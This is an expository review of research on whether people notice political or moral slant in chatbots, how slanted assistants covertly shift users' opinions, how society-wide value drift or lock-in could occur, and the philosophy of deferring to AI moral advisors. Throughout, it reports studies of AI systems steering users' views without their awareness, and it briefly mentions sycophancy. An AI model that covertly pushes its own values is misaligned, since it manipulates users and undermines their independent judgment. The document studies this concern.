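Researchers can test whether people notice a difference in values by giving an AI a known slant and asking users about it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without being told that it might be biased. They discussed two obscure political topics with it, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end). They also imagined being a mayor and asked it for advice on dividing leftover funds between public safety, education, welfare and veterans' services.

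The slanted models influenced people, including those from the opposite party. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. In one conversation, a Republican initially supported laws that allow more apartment buildings. The conservative model kept bringing up traffic, property values and the character of neighbourhoods. The participant told it "You make some great points" and ended up strongly opposing the laws.

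Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the models had been "biased in any way". Among people who had used a slanted model, 54% said the models probably or definitely had been.

The 54% may include people who didn't detect the slant, since many people think all AI is biased and some would say so about a neutral model. If 40% of those who used the neutral model also called it biased, the slant would account for only 14 of the 54 percentage points. The analysis set aside the neutral group's answers to this question, so it can't separate detection from general suspicion. Participants also did not have to say which way the model leaned.

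Fisher and colleagues report that people who noticed the bias were influenced as much as people who did not, though they warn that the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Their analysis could miss a difference even in a very large sample, because it tests whether people who noticed the bias moved further left or right on average than everyone else. If noticing protects people, it should reduce movement to the left among users of the liberal model and movement to the right among users of the conservative one, and these two effects would largely cancel out in the average.

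The same problem affects the study's more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI offers some protection. The main evidence is that Democrats who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI moved further left on conservative topics, on average across all three models. That doesn't show that the slanted models affected them less, so it's still unclear whether noticing a slant or understanding AI protects people.

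People seem better at noticing a slant when they know the topic and can compare answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of unlabelled answers from 24 models on 30 prominent political issues. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

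Democrats therefore noticed a slant that suited them. But someone who asks a chatbot about gun control normally sees only one answer, with no second answer to reveal what the first left out. The raters also knew they were supposed to look for slant. Ratings of slant are also only impressions, because an accurate answer can seem partisan to someone who dislikes the facts.

### Moral values have no party labels

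No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving people an AI whose moral outlook differs from theirs and asking whether they can tell. Lyu and colleagues had suitable chatbots, one arguing from duties and the other from consequences, but they reported how far people's views shifted, not what people noticed.

A moral slant may be harder to notice than a political one. Most Americans know which party wants to spend more on welfare, so they can tell whether an answer leans left or right. Fewer could say what someone who values fairness over loyalty would advise about the laptop.

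Advice can also be slanted by what it leaves out. Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference in the persuasion techniques that their three models used, but the conservative model talked more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about equality. A chatbot that gives little weight to promises could likewise give the seller an accurate account of market prices and the value of $100, and never mention that the uncle was counting on the laptop. Nothing in that reply would be false or absurd. People turned against advice that cited fortune-telling squirrels, but that only shows that they can spot a ridiculous reason. An advisor with different values can usually offer sensible reasons.

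People may do better on moral questions. Most of Fisher and colleagues' participants knew nothing about the obscure topics beforehand, so they had little to compare the model's view with. But nearly everyone has opinions about lying and keeping promises, so they may notice quickly when a chatbot treats a lie as trivial. They would probably have more trouble with close cases, where the chatbot agrees that promises matter but gives them slightly less weight than they do.

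When users do notice a problem, they may also be reacting to something other than values. Velez and colleagues note that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were easy to spot because they had nothing to do with what users had asked. To avoid this problem in their own experiment, Velez and colleagues had another AI check each mention of basic income and delete closing paragraphs in which it seemed forced. Moral considerations are relevant to most requests for personal advice, so a chatbot can express its moral outlook there without changing the subject.

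### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best evidence on whether people detect an AI's influence comes from writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant set up to either favour or criticise social media.

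People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions also shifted, but by less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of people whose assistant shared their opinion disagreed, and only 30% of those whose assistant opposed it, even though the assistant took its assigned side in 86% of the full sentences it wrote. The share who noticed the bias may be higher, because someone could see that the suggestions were one-sided and still find them reasonable.

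The 10% figure has another weakness. To find out who had agreed with the assistant from the start, the researchers asked people after the task what they had thought before it. These answers had shifted slightly towards the assistant's side, so some people whom the assistant had persuaded may have remembered agreeing with it all along.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. About 34% of those who shared its opinion said that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not share it.

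That is probably true of what people wrote, because the posts changed a great deal, but it is less clear for what they believed. A 10-point difference in the survey could come from as few as one person in ten changing their answer, so many of those who denied any influence on their opinion could have been right, as in Krügel and colleagues' study. To show that particular people are wrong about whether they were influenced, researchers need to know what each person thought beforehand.

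*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant suggested text favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift was larger than among people who only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. It also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

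In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Weeks later, they wrote about the topic, some with an AI assistant slanted towards one side. The opinions of people who used the slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while the opinions of those without it did not. Most people who used it called it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

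Two of these topics, the death penalty and voting rights, involve moral disagreement, so this is some of the closest evidence on moral views. But opinions about the death penalty, like those about basic income, also depend on facts, such as whether executions deter murder.

### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. According to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift in opinion. The experiment's 1,097 participants were spread over several groups and four topics, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely.

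The content of the warning may have been part of the problem. Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation, which would lead people to look for false claims. But an assistant can also steer someone with true claims that all favor one side, and checking each claim won't reveal the slant.

Another possibility is that people were persuaded by their own writing. They may have adjusted their opinion to match what they had just written, inferred their opinion from it, or had the assistant's side fresh in their minds. Williams-Ceci says the experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Under any of them, a person who learns that the assistant was biased has still written an essay arguing for its side, and may see no reason to give up a view that now feels like theirs.

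Other warnings have worked better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a short message describing a model as biased against the reader's party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. But most of the effect remained, and the people who resisted had not necessarily detected anything themselves. They may have discounted everything the model said, including its good arguments.

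*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning helped with a different kind of task. Participants classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased, first with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes and then without it. Those who had read a warning that the AI could be wrong were less likely to pick up its bias. The warning gave them a reason to look at the cells again, and they could apply a rule from the instructions, which said whether a larger share of dark or light cells indicated the disease. The laptop seller can reread the chatbot's advice but has no such rule for checking how much weight it gives to promises.

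### Why experience teaches slowly

People might still learn an advisor's values through long use, as they learn a friend's. But a difference in values can look much like ordinary error. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 moral questions, 18 routine and 2 hard. One chatbot's different values lead it to disagree with the user on 10% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones. Another shares the user's values but makes random mistakes on 10% of all questions.

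| | Different values | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreements in 18 routine cases | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected disagreements in 2 hard cases | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Typical chance variation (standard deviation) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Probability of four or more disagreements | 25% | 13% |

The expected difference between the chatbots is 0.6 disagreements, less than half of what chance typically produces, so a user who counts three disagreements has learned almost nothing about which chatbot they have. Someone who kept only a running total would need about 450 questions for the expected difference to reach twice the chance variation.

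Users can learn much more from hard cases. In 20 of them, the chatbot with different values would disagree about eight times and the one that makes random mistakes about twice, a difference most people would notice. But if only one question in ten is hard, a user would have to ask 200 questions to get 20 hard ones. At one moral question a week, that would take nearly four years, and the company will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

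These numbers are invented, and a chatbot whose values differed more sharply would be easier to catch. The example also oversimplifies the task by assuming that users always know what they think. People are least sure in hard cases, so a disagreement there may feel more like helpful advice than a clash of values.

### When the user's own view moves

People notice a disagreement by comparing the chatbot's verdict with their own, but its advice can change their verdict before they compare. Suppose the chatbot with different values changes users' minds in half of the hard cases where they disagree with it, and they don't remember having leaned the other way. They will then notice a disagreement in only 20% of hard cases instead of 40%. The expected total falls from 2.6 to 2.2, almost the same as for the chatbot that makes random mistakes.

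The more persuasive the chatbot is, the harder its values are to detect. If it persuaded the user in every hard case, the user would notice only the disagreements over routine questions, of which 1.8 are expected. They would then conclude that it agreed with them more often than the error-prone chatbot that shares their values did.

People can check whether an AI has changed their mind if they write down their own answer before asking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had everyone's earlier answers, so they could show that opinions had moved. The participants had only their memories and mostly denied it. A laptop seller who writes "keep the promise" before opening the chatbot can compare that with what they think afterwards. But many people ask because they haven't made up their minds, so they have no earlier answer to write down.

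## Could a few AI systems shift a whole society's values?

Someone whose values have drifted after years of consulting a chatbot may find out from other people, such as an old friend who remarks that they used to take promises more seriously. But if the friend has been consulting the same chatbot, both may have drifted without either noticing.

The argument that AI could shift a whole society's values has three premises: many people consult a few systems, the systems lean the same way, and small individual shifts add up. The shared lean is crucial because shifts in different directions mostly cancel out. Parents, priests and friends have always influenced people's values, but they disagree with one another. Suppose advice shifts each of 10,000 people by 2 points on some moral scale. If they all have different advisors, who lean in random directions, the average typically moves by about 0.02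 points, compared with 2 points if they all have the same advisor.

Researchers call reliance on the same few systems "algorithmic monoculture". *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews evidence that this reliance narrows what people produce. In one experiment, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse.

### Wei Dai's worry

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised an early version of this concern in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The relevant posts, listed in the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety*, include *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Dai argued that even an AI that does what its users want could accidentally corrupt their values. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and human values might fail similarly if AI changes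 people's circumstances faster than their moral thinking can adapt. Users could also ask an AI for moral arguments and get ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

The other neglected problem is deliberate manipulation. Dai thinks attackers have the advantage because they can easily check whether someone has changed their mind, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Dai's list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* adds "premature value lock-in", which means making people's present values permanent before they have had a chance to improve.

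These are arguments, not data. People also have some protection from bad arguments. Someone who hears a clever case for a massacre will probably reject it because the conclusion is horrifying. But that reaction won't help against an argument that makes promises seem slightly less important.

### Do the systems lean the same way?

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that LLMs' values were very similar to one another, while people's varied widely. Yet in everyday dilemmas, the models ranked values in almost the same order as people did on average (a correlation of 0.99). Systems like these might make a society more uniform by pulling people with unusual values towards the average, without moving the average much.

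Other tests do find a political lean. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight than the US public to moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. More capable models differed more from the public. However, the study used few questions, and it also found consistent differences between models from different companies.

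In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. When asked directly, however, they expressed a favourable view of atheism, so testing a model's stated opinions could miss how it changes the opinions in other people's writing.

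There is also some evidence that different models shift people's values in the same direction. The brief shift towards personal values that Rahman and colleagues found was similar for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but participants' value rankings did not become detectably more alike. A society's values can shift without becoming more uniform if everyone's values move by the same amount in the same direction.

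### One model in many languages

A chatbot might preserve moral differences between countries if it reflected local values in each language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, does so. They asked it to rate how justifiable 13 acts were, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that two international surveys had used in each country. They compared its answers with those of the people surveyed.

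The model's answers varied by language, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. This similarity came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the answers clustered around Western values. Its answers condemned bribery and tax cheating almost everywhere, and more strongly than most populations do. On political violence, however, its answers differed more between countries than people's answers did.

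The direction of some shifts is unclear. One passage in the paper describes the model as stricter than non-Western populations on questions such as abortion, which is hard to reconcile with its answers clustering around more permissive Western values. Some of the uniformity also comes from the method, because the researchers varied the language without telling the model which country they meant, so the same Spanish answers represented Argentina, Chile and Mexico. A chatbot that knows where its user lives might reflect local values better. But *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found only sparse and inconsistent links between models' judgments in a language and the moral values of its speakers.

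### People who learned a machine's bias

A bias could grow if AI influences people and developers then train new models on what those people write. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested one round of this loop. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers gave "sad" 65% of the time.

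Another 50 people then did the task, giving their own answer for each face before seeing the system's. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before they had seen any of the system's answers, and 61% of the time in the last block of trials. Because they answered first each time, they weren't just copying the system but had picked up its bias. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

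The system exaggerated the bias because guessing the more common answer is a good way to predict noisy data. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. Moral opinions are often divided too, so a system that learns to give the most likely answer could give the majority opinion every time, even when the majority is narrow.

People who thought the system's answers came from another person picked up less of the bias, reaching 55% in the last block.

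A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

None of these tasks involved judging right and wrong, and the researchers did not test whether the biases lasted. They also did not train a second system on the answers of people the first had influenced, so the experiments can't show that a bias keeps growing from one round to the next.

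### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a population could become trapped in a false belief when people and an AI repeatedly learn from each other. In their mathematical model, people and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and shares their belief with the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, but it partly repeats what they told the AI. They therefore count their own beliefs twice and become overconfident, and the AI learns from that inflated confidence in the next round.

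A trust level of 0 means ignoring someone's belief, and 1 means giving it as much weight as one's own. The group locks in to a false belief if:

- number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people, lock-in can occur if the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI are both just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person's opinion tends to fall as a group grows, so even a billion users would not make lock-in certain. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own, which is a much stronger condition.

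The model also assumes there is a true answer for everyone to measure. Moral questions may not have one, but double counting could still make people more certain than their reasons justify.

The researchers also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four controversial topics. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four. But GPT-4.1-Nano generated the responses of both the people and the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence, so we can infer little from this about how real people would behave.

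Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, though some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results. Among the heaviest users, diversity declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

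Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Users might have changed what they asked because the new versions were better at different tasks. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor measure of their values, so the data are only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

### A simple model of drift

The size of any shift would depend on how often people consult an AI, how far each consultation moves them, and how long they keep consulting it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone consults an AI once a week and each consultation closes 0.2% of the remaining gap between their view and the AI's. After five years, or 260 consultations, the gap would be 0.998²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.59 of its original size, so they would have moved about 41% of the way to the AI's view.

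People may also drift back towards their original view, as they remember old convictions or see the results of acting on new ones. If they lose 1% of their total shift each week, they stop moving when the weekly pull equals the weekly return. With the shift written as *s*:

- 0.002 × (1 − *s*) = 0.01 × *s*
- *s* = 0.002 ÷ 0.012 = 0.17

The shift therefore levels off at about 17% of the original gap, however long they keep asking. The table gives the results for other rates of return.

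| Return each week | Shift after one year | Shift after five years | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 36% | 67% |
| 1% | 8% | 16% | 17% |
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The first three rows are almost the same after a year, but their eventual shifts range from 17% to 100%. So it could be hard to distinguish a modest influence from an overwhelming one, even in a year-long experiment. No study has measured the rate of return over years.

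Short studies suggest that changes in opinion can fade quickly. In Velez and colleagues' trial run, a change in opinion about social media faded by roughly a sixth each week. At that rate, the shift in this example would level off near 1%. But an opinion that someone picks up in a week and never hears again may fade faster than a moral outlook repeated in every piece of advice they get for years.

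The rate of return also depends on other people. Suppose half of the 1% return comes from friends who still hold the original view. If those friends use the same AI and drift at the same speed, they no longer pull anyone back, so only the other half of the return remains. The shift then levels off at 0.002 ÷ 0.007, or about 29%. Measuring the effect on isolated users could therefore underestimate the effect on a society.

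### Friends, rivals and mirrors

Friends can also pass on the AI's influence, so social influence does not always work against it. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which people's opinions depend partly on their original views and partly on their friends' AI-edited posts. In one example, everyone gives their original view a weight of 30%, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards its preferred opinion. In a network where friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by 1.9 times the bias from a single round of edits. In simulations using part of Twitter's real network, the multiple reached 8.9. The bias being multiplied may be small, and the multiples depend heavily on how much weight people give their original views.

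Competing systems would weaken the argument more directly if they leaned in different directions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and found systematic differences between model families. A company can also create a lean through the instructions it gives a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that X's feature for explaining posts, which uses Grok, supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. The bias largely disappeared when they removed one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives".

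AI systems with opposing moral leanings may shift individuals' values even if their effects cancel out in the society's average. If people choose the system that already matches their values, rival systems could push them further apart.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal assistants that learn their users' values and then reinforce them. Each assistant pulls its user towards that person's own past values, rather than pulling everyone towards a single outlook. With the paper's default settings, a user's values trail a steadily changing society by 40 time steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. Sycophancy makes this worse in the model, because users don't notice that the assistant's picture of them is out of date. However, the model treats values that fit current social conditions as the best ones, and Tomašev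 and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes right.

### If the shared lean is an improvement

A society's values can also change for the better. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate at estimating how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. If an AI's moral judgment were better than most people's, wide use could spread the improvement quickly. For example, GPT-4o-mini seems to treat bribery as a serious wrong, and many people would welcome a society that did the same.

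But a better advisor can make a group worse at correcting its mistakes. Suppose the right answer to some question is 10, and two people guess 8 and 12. Each is off by 2, but their average is right. If both consult an AI and answer 11, each is closer to the truth, but their average is now wrong. They also agree, so they have less reason to check their answer.

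## When should people rely on an AI's moral judgment, and what helps them do it well?

People can rely on a chatbot for different parts of a moral decision. The laptop seller might ask it for facts, such as the fees for selling online, or ask whether selling online fits principles the seller already holds. The seller might also let it settle the moral question. Philosophers who want machines to give moral advice mostly defend the more modest uses, while critics of moral deference object to letting a machine decide what is right.

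### An advisor that applies the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the observation that people often fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or what happens to the rubbish in the nearest bin. Racist intuitions can distort the judgments of people who sincerely believe in equality. Even someone who judges well may behave badly when low blood sugar makes them aggressive.

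They propose software that would help. The user tells it which principles matter, or answers questions about example cases so it can infer them. It then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those principles. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes a more recent design, treats this proposal as the founding model for such advisors.

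Giubilini and Savulescu base the advisor on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge described by the philosopher Roderick Firth. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. In Firth's theory, moral statements are about how this observer would react, for example with approval. Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same answer, the advisor gives answers that depend on the user. Its advice to eat at a particular restaurant means that the user ought to eat there if they want to reduce animal suffering.

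Suppose the seller tells such an advisor that they keep promises unless the cost is serious. The advisor points out that fees and postage would take $40 of the extra $100, and that the seller once turned down $150 rather than let a friend down, so it recommends selling to the uncle. The seller can check the fees, remember turning down the $150 and see how the recommendation follows. They have relied on the advisor a good deal without adopting any of its values.

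This works because the seller's principle nearly settles the case. More often, someone cares about promises, family and money but doesn't know how much each should count. An advisor could estimate the weights from the person's earlier decisions, but it would have to decide which of those were considered judgments and which were lapses. Two advisors that did this differently could give the same person opposite advice, even though both based it on that person's own values. An ordinary chatbot is even further from the proposal, because it usually answers without asking what the user's principles are.

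The AI would also reflect its designers' values. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to build in filters that, for instance, stop it from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right. They also hope that later versions would encourage people to improve their principles, perhaps by telling them what admired moral leaders had chosen, and would ideally act as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". Such an AI might do a lot of good, but it would need a separate defence because it would no longer just apply principles the user had chosen.

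Some of its advice would be unwelcome. A user who wants to help others as effectively as possible might learn that this means giving away half their income. They could give a third instead, or decide that the principle is too demanding. The result of this back-and-forth is what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. The benefit depends on the user arguing back. Giubilini and Savulescu also admit that users would judge the advice by the same criteria that produced it, so a person with bad principles may find bad advice convincing.

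### What the seller lacks after deferring

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), the philosopher Robert Howell imagines a search engine that answers moral questions. Suppose it is always right and the laptop seller knows this. Its answer is that the seller should keep the promise, and the seller does so without understanding why. The uncle gets the laptop, so any remaining objection must be about the seller rather than the outcome.

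Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argues that people like the seller can know what is right but lack moral understanding. If the uncle asks why the seller turned down $300, the seller can only mention the search engine. Someone who understands why the promise matters can explain it in their own words and work out what to do in similar cases. Hills thinks moral understanding is important because acting well involves doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

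Part of this objection weakens as the advisor improves. The seller may be unable to work out whether the promise still holds once the uncle has bought another laptop, but can look that up too. The part about motives remains. Someone who consults the search engine presumably wants to do the right thing, which is a decent motive but not the same as caring about the uncle.

Howell's own explanation concerns character. An honest person believes that promises matter, feels uneasy about breaking one, and notices when they have made one. A belief taken from a search engine may come without that unease or attentiveness, so the seller might hand over the laptop but resent the uncle for weeks. They might also forget a casual promise to phone on Sunday because it never struck them as a moral matter. Even a perfect search engine would not prevent such lapses, because it can answer only the questions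 that people think to ask. Howell still accepts that someone who lacks a virtue may do better by deferring than by trusting their own judgment.

Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why deferring about morality seems odd when deferring about facts does not. It seems normal for someone selling a laptop to learn from a website that it is worth $300. It seems stranger for them to learn from a website that breaking a certain promise would be wrong, if they already know all the facts and see nothing wrong with it. Yet if there are moral truths, some people presumably know more of them than others do, and others should be able to learn from them.

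Deferring to others on moral questions may seem odd because nobody can tell who the moral experts are. But in Howell's example, the seller knows that the search engine is always right. Anyone who still finds the seller's deference odd must have another reason, such as those Hills and Howell give. People who no longer find it odd were probably worried about reliability.

Landes and colleagues mention other objections philosophers have raised to deference, including that it is inauthentic and that people who defer contribute less to their moral community. The objection about community is stronger against a widely used AI than against a wise friend, because if millions of people defer to the same system, few of them will be able to notice its mistakes.

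### When refusing to defer hurts someone else

These objections are mostly about what deference does to the person who defers. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), replies that other people suffer when someone insists on their own worse judgment. He describes a person who tends to support wars and later regrets it, and who has a friend with a better record. Enoch thinks this person should follow the friend's judgment when voting on the next war, because relying on their own would expose others to a greater risk of being seriously wronged.

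Suppose the seller would judge 70 of 100 such promises correctly, and the search engine 90. The seller would make 30 mistakes by deciding alone and 10 by deferring to the search engine. If each mistake wrongs one person, deciding alone wrongs 20 more people. They would have good reason to object, and "I wanted to understand it for myself" would be a poor answer.

The strength of this reply depends on the stakes and on how much time there is. If the uncle needs the laptop to start a job on Monday, and the seller trusts the search engine's judgment more than their own, the seller should probably follow its advice now and try to understand it later. If the sale is a month away, the seller can ask for the reasons and think them through, and may reach the same decision while also understanding it. Practice could also improve the seller's judgment, which would protect people whenever the seller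 doesn't think to ask the search engine.

The reply also depends on the search engine being right 90 times in 100, and no such figure is available for a real chatbot. If the search engine were actually right only 60 times in 100, deferring to it would wrong 10 more people than deciding alone.

### The missing track record

People can come to trust a weather forecaster because anyone can check the forecasts. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who teaches that there are more than four phases of matter. Students can reasonably believe this without creating those phases themselves, because the physicist seems to know the subject and other physicists can check the claim by experiment.

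People usually can't check moral advice against a measurement, as they can check a rain forecast against a rain gauge. The seller can find out whether the uncle was upset, but how much his being upset should count is part of the moral question.

There is no answer key for checking human advice either, but the seller can see how a friend treats people, what the friend has given up to keep her word, and whether she follows her own advice. The seller has much less evidence about a chatbot, and its company may replace the model within months. Landes and colleagues add that LLMs don't produce advice out of concern for the truth, though they argue this matters only to people who defer to that advice.

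Enoch's example suggests that one way to build a record is to look back at past judgments. The friend had a good record because the person came to agree with the friend's judgments about earlier wars. The seller could likewise save a chatbot's advice and judge it a year later. This works less well if the seller has consulted the same chatbot throughout the year, because it may have influenced how the seller judges the advice. A later verdict reached without the chatbot's help, or by someone who doesn't use it, would be better evidence.

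### What could replace a track record

Consistency is the easiest quality to test. Suppose researchers put 100 dilemmas to a chatbot in two equivalent wordings, and it gives opposite answers to 20 of them. If each dilemma has one right answer, one answer in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers (10%) are wrong. The researchers can establish this without knowing the right answer to any dilemma. The true error rate could be much higher, since both answers could be wrong in each of the other 80 pairs. For example, a chatbot that always recommended taking the money would be perfectly consistent, even when taking it was wrong.

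When people agree about a moral case, their agreement can serve as a rough answer key for testing an AI advisor. Few people would dispute that torturing someone for fun is wrong, so an advisor that approves of it has failed. Suppose an advisor gets 300 randomly chosen clear cases right. An advisor with a 1% error rate on such cases would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so this one's error rate is probably below 1%. But the result is little evidence of how well it handles close cases, where it has to weigh one real consideration against another.

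Cases that used to divide people would be a harder test. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, though many educated people once defended it. If a model trained only on texts from a time when slavery was widely accepted still condemned it, that would be some evidence that the model could recognize moral errors in the opinions it had learned from. A modern chatbot's condemnation is much weaker evidence, because its training data already reflect today's agreement that slavery was wrong.

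A good advisor should also be open about which questions are contested. Researchers could test whether it is less confident on questions that divide thoughtful people. Lower confidence would tell users when to be careful, but disagreement is an imperfect sign that a question is hard, because some of it comes from prejudice or self-interest. An advisor could also pass the test by calling every question contested, so the test should also require it to be firm about clear cases.

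Tests like these are better at exposing bad advisors than at identifying good ones. Even with them, the usual reasons for deferring to an expert are weakest in close cases, where people most want help. People have better reasons to trust the factual parts of moral advice. The seller can look up what a chatbot says about the fees, or about whether the law treats a spoken promise as binding, and researchers can measure how often such claims are true. Using a chatbot to find overlooked considerations also takes little trust. If it mentions that the uncle may have turned down another laptop, the seller can phone him and ask.

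### Labels, warnings and other remedies

Several remedies might help people rely on AI advice more sensibly, but the evidence on moral judgments is uneven. Much of it comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

| Remedy | Evidence on moral judgments | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling advice as AI-written | Direct | The advice kept most or all of its influence |
| Warning users about bias | Two moral and political topics, including the death penalty | No detectable protection |
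| Asking questions instead of giving verdicts | Indirect | Chatbots that recommended nothing still briefly shifted people's values |
| Presenting several views | Indirect | Most cadets who followed one recommendation changed again after a conflicting one |
| Recording one's own view first | Indirect | People still moved towards the advice |

A label could not do much more than this because it shows readers where advice came from, not how good it is. General warnings are similarly limited because they don't help people separate a model's good arguments from its bad ones. A more specific warning might be more useful. For example, if users were told that a chatbot tends to change its verdict when someone rewords the question, they could reword their own question and check whether the verdict changes.

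### Asking instead of telling

Socratic design tries to change what the AI does instead of what people know about it. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that an advisor which takes in someone's values and returns a verdict leaves that person too little to do. They propose an assistant that helps people reason by supplying facts, asking what they mean by their terms, pointing out faulty logic and testing whether their view is plausible.

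In *Rage against the authority machines* (2025), Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai argue that moral advice improves people when it inspires them to act well, and that merely telling them what to do risks weakening their moral skills. Liew and colleagues also describe a view among scholars that artificial moral advisors should help people reflect, not act as arbiters.

In the laptop example, a Socratic assistant might ask whether the uncle has stopped looking for another one, and whether the seller would mind if the uncle broke a similar promise. A seller who decides to keep the promise after answering those questions can explain why. If the uncle turns out to have bought another laptop, the seller will know why that matters. This answers much of Hills's objection but less of Howell's, because even an assistant that asks good questions can only help when somebody opens it.

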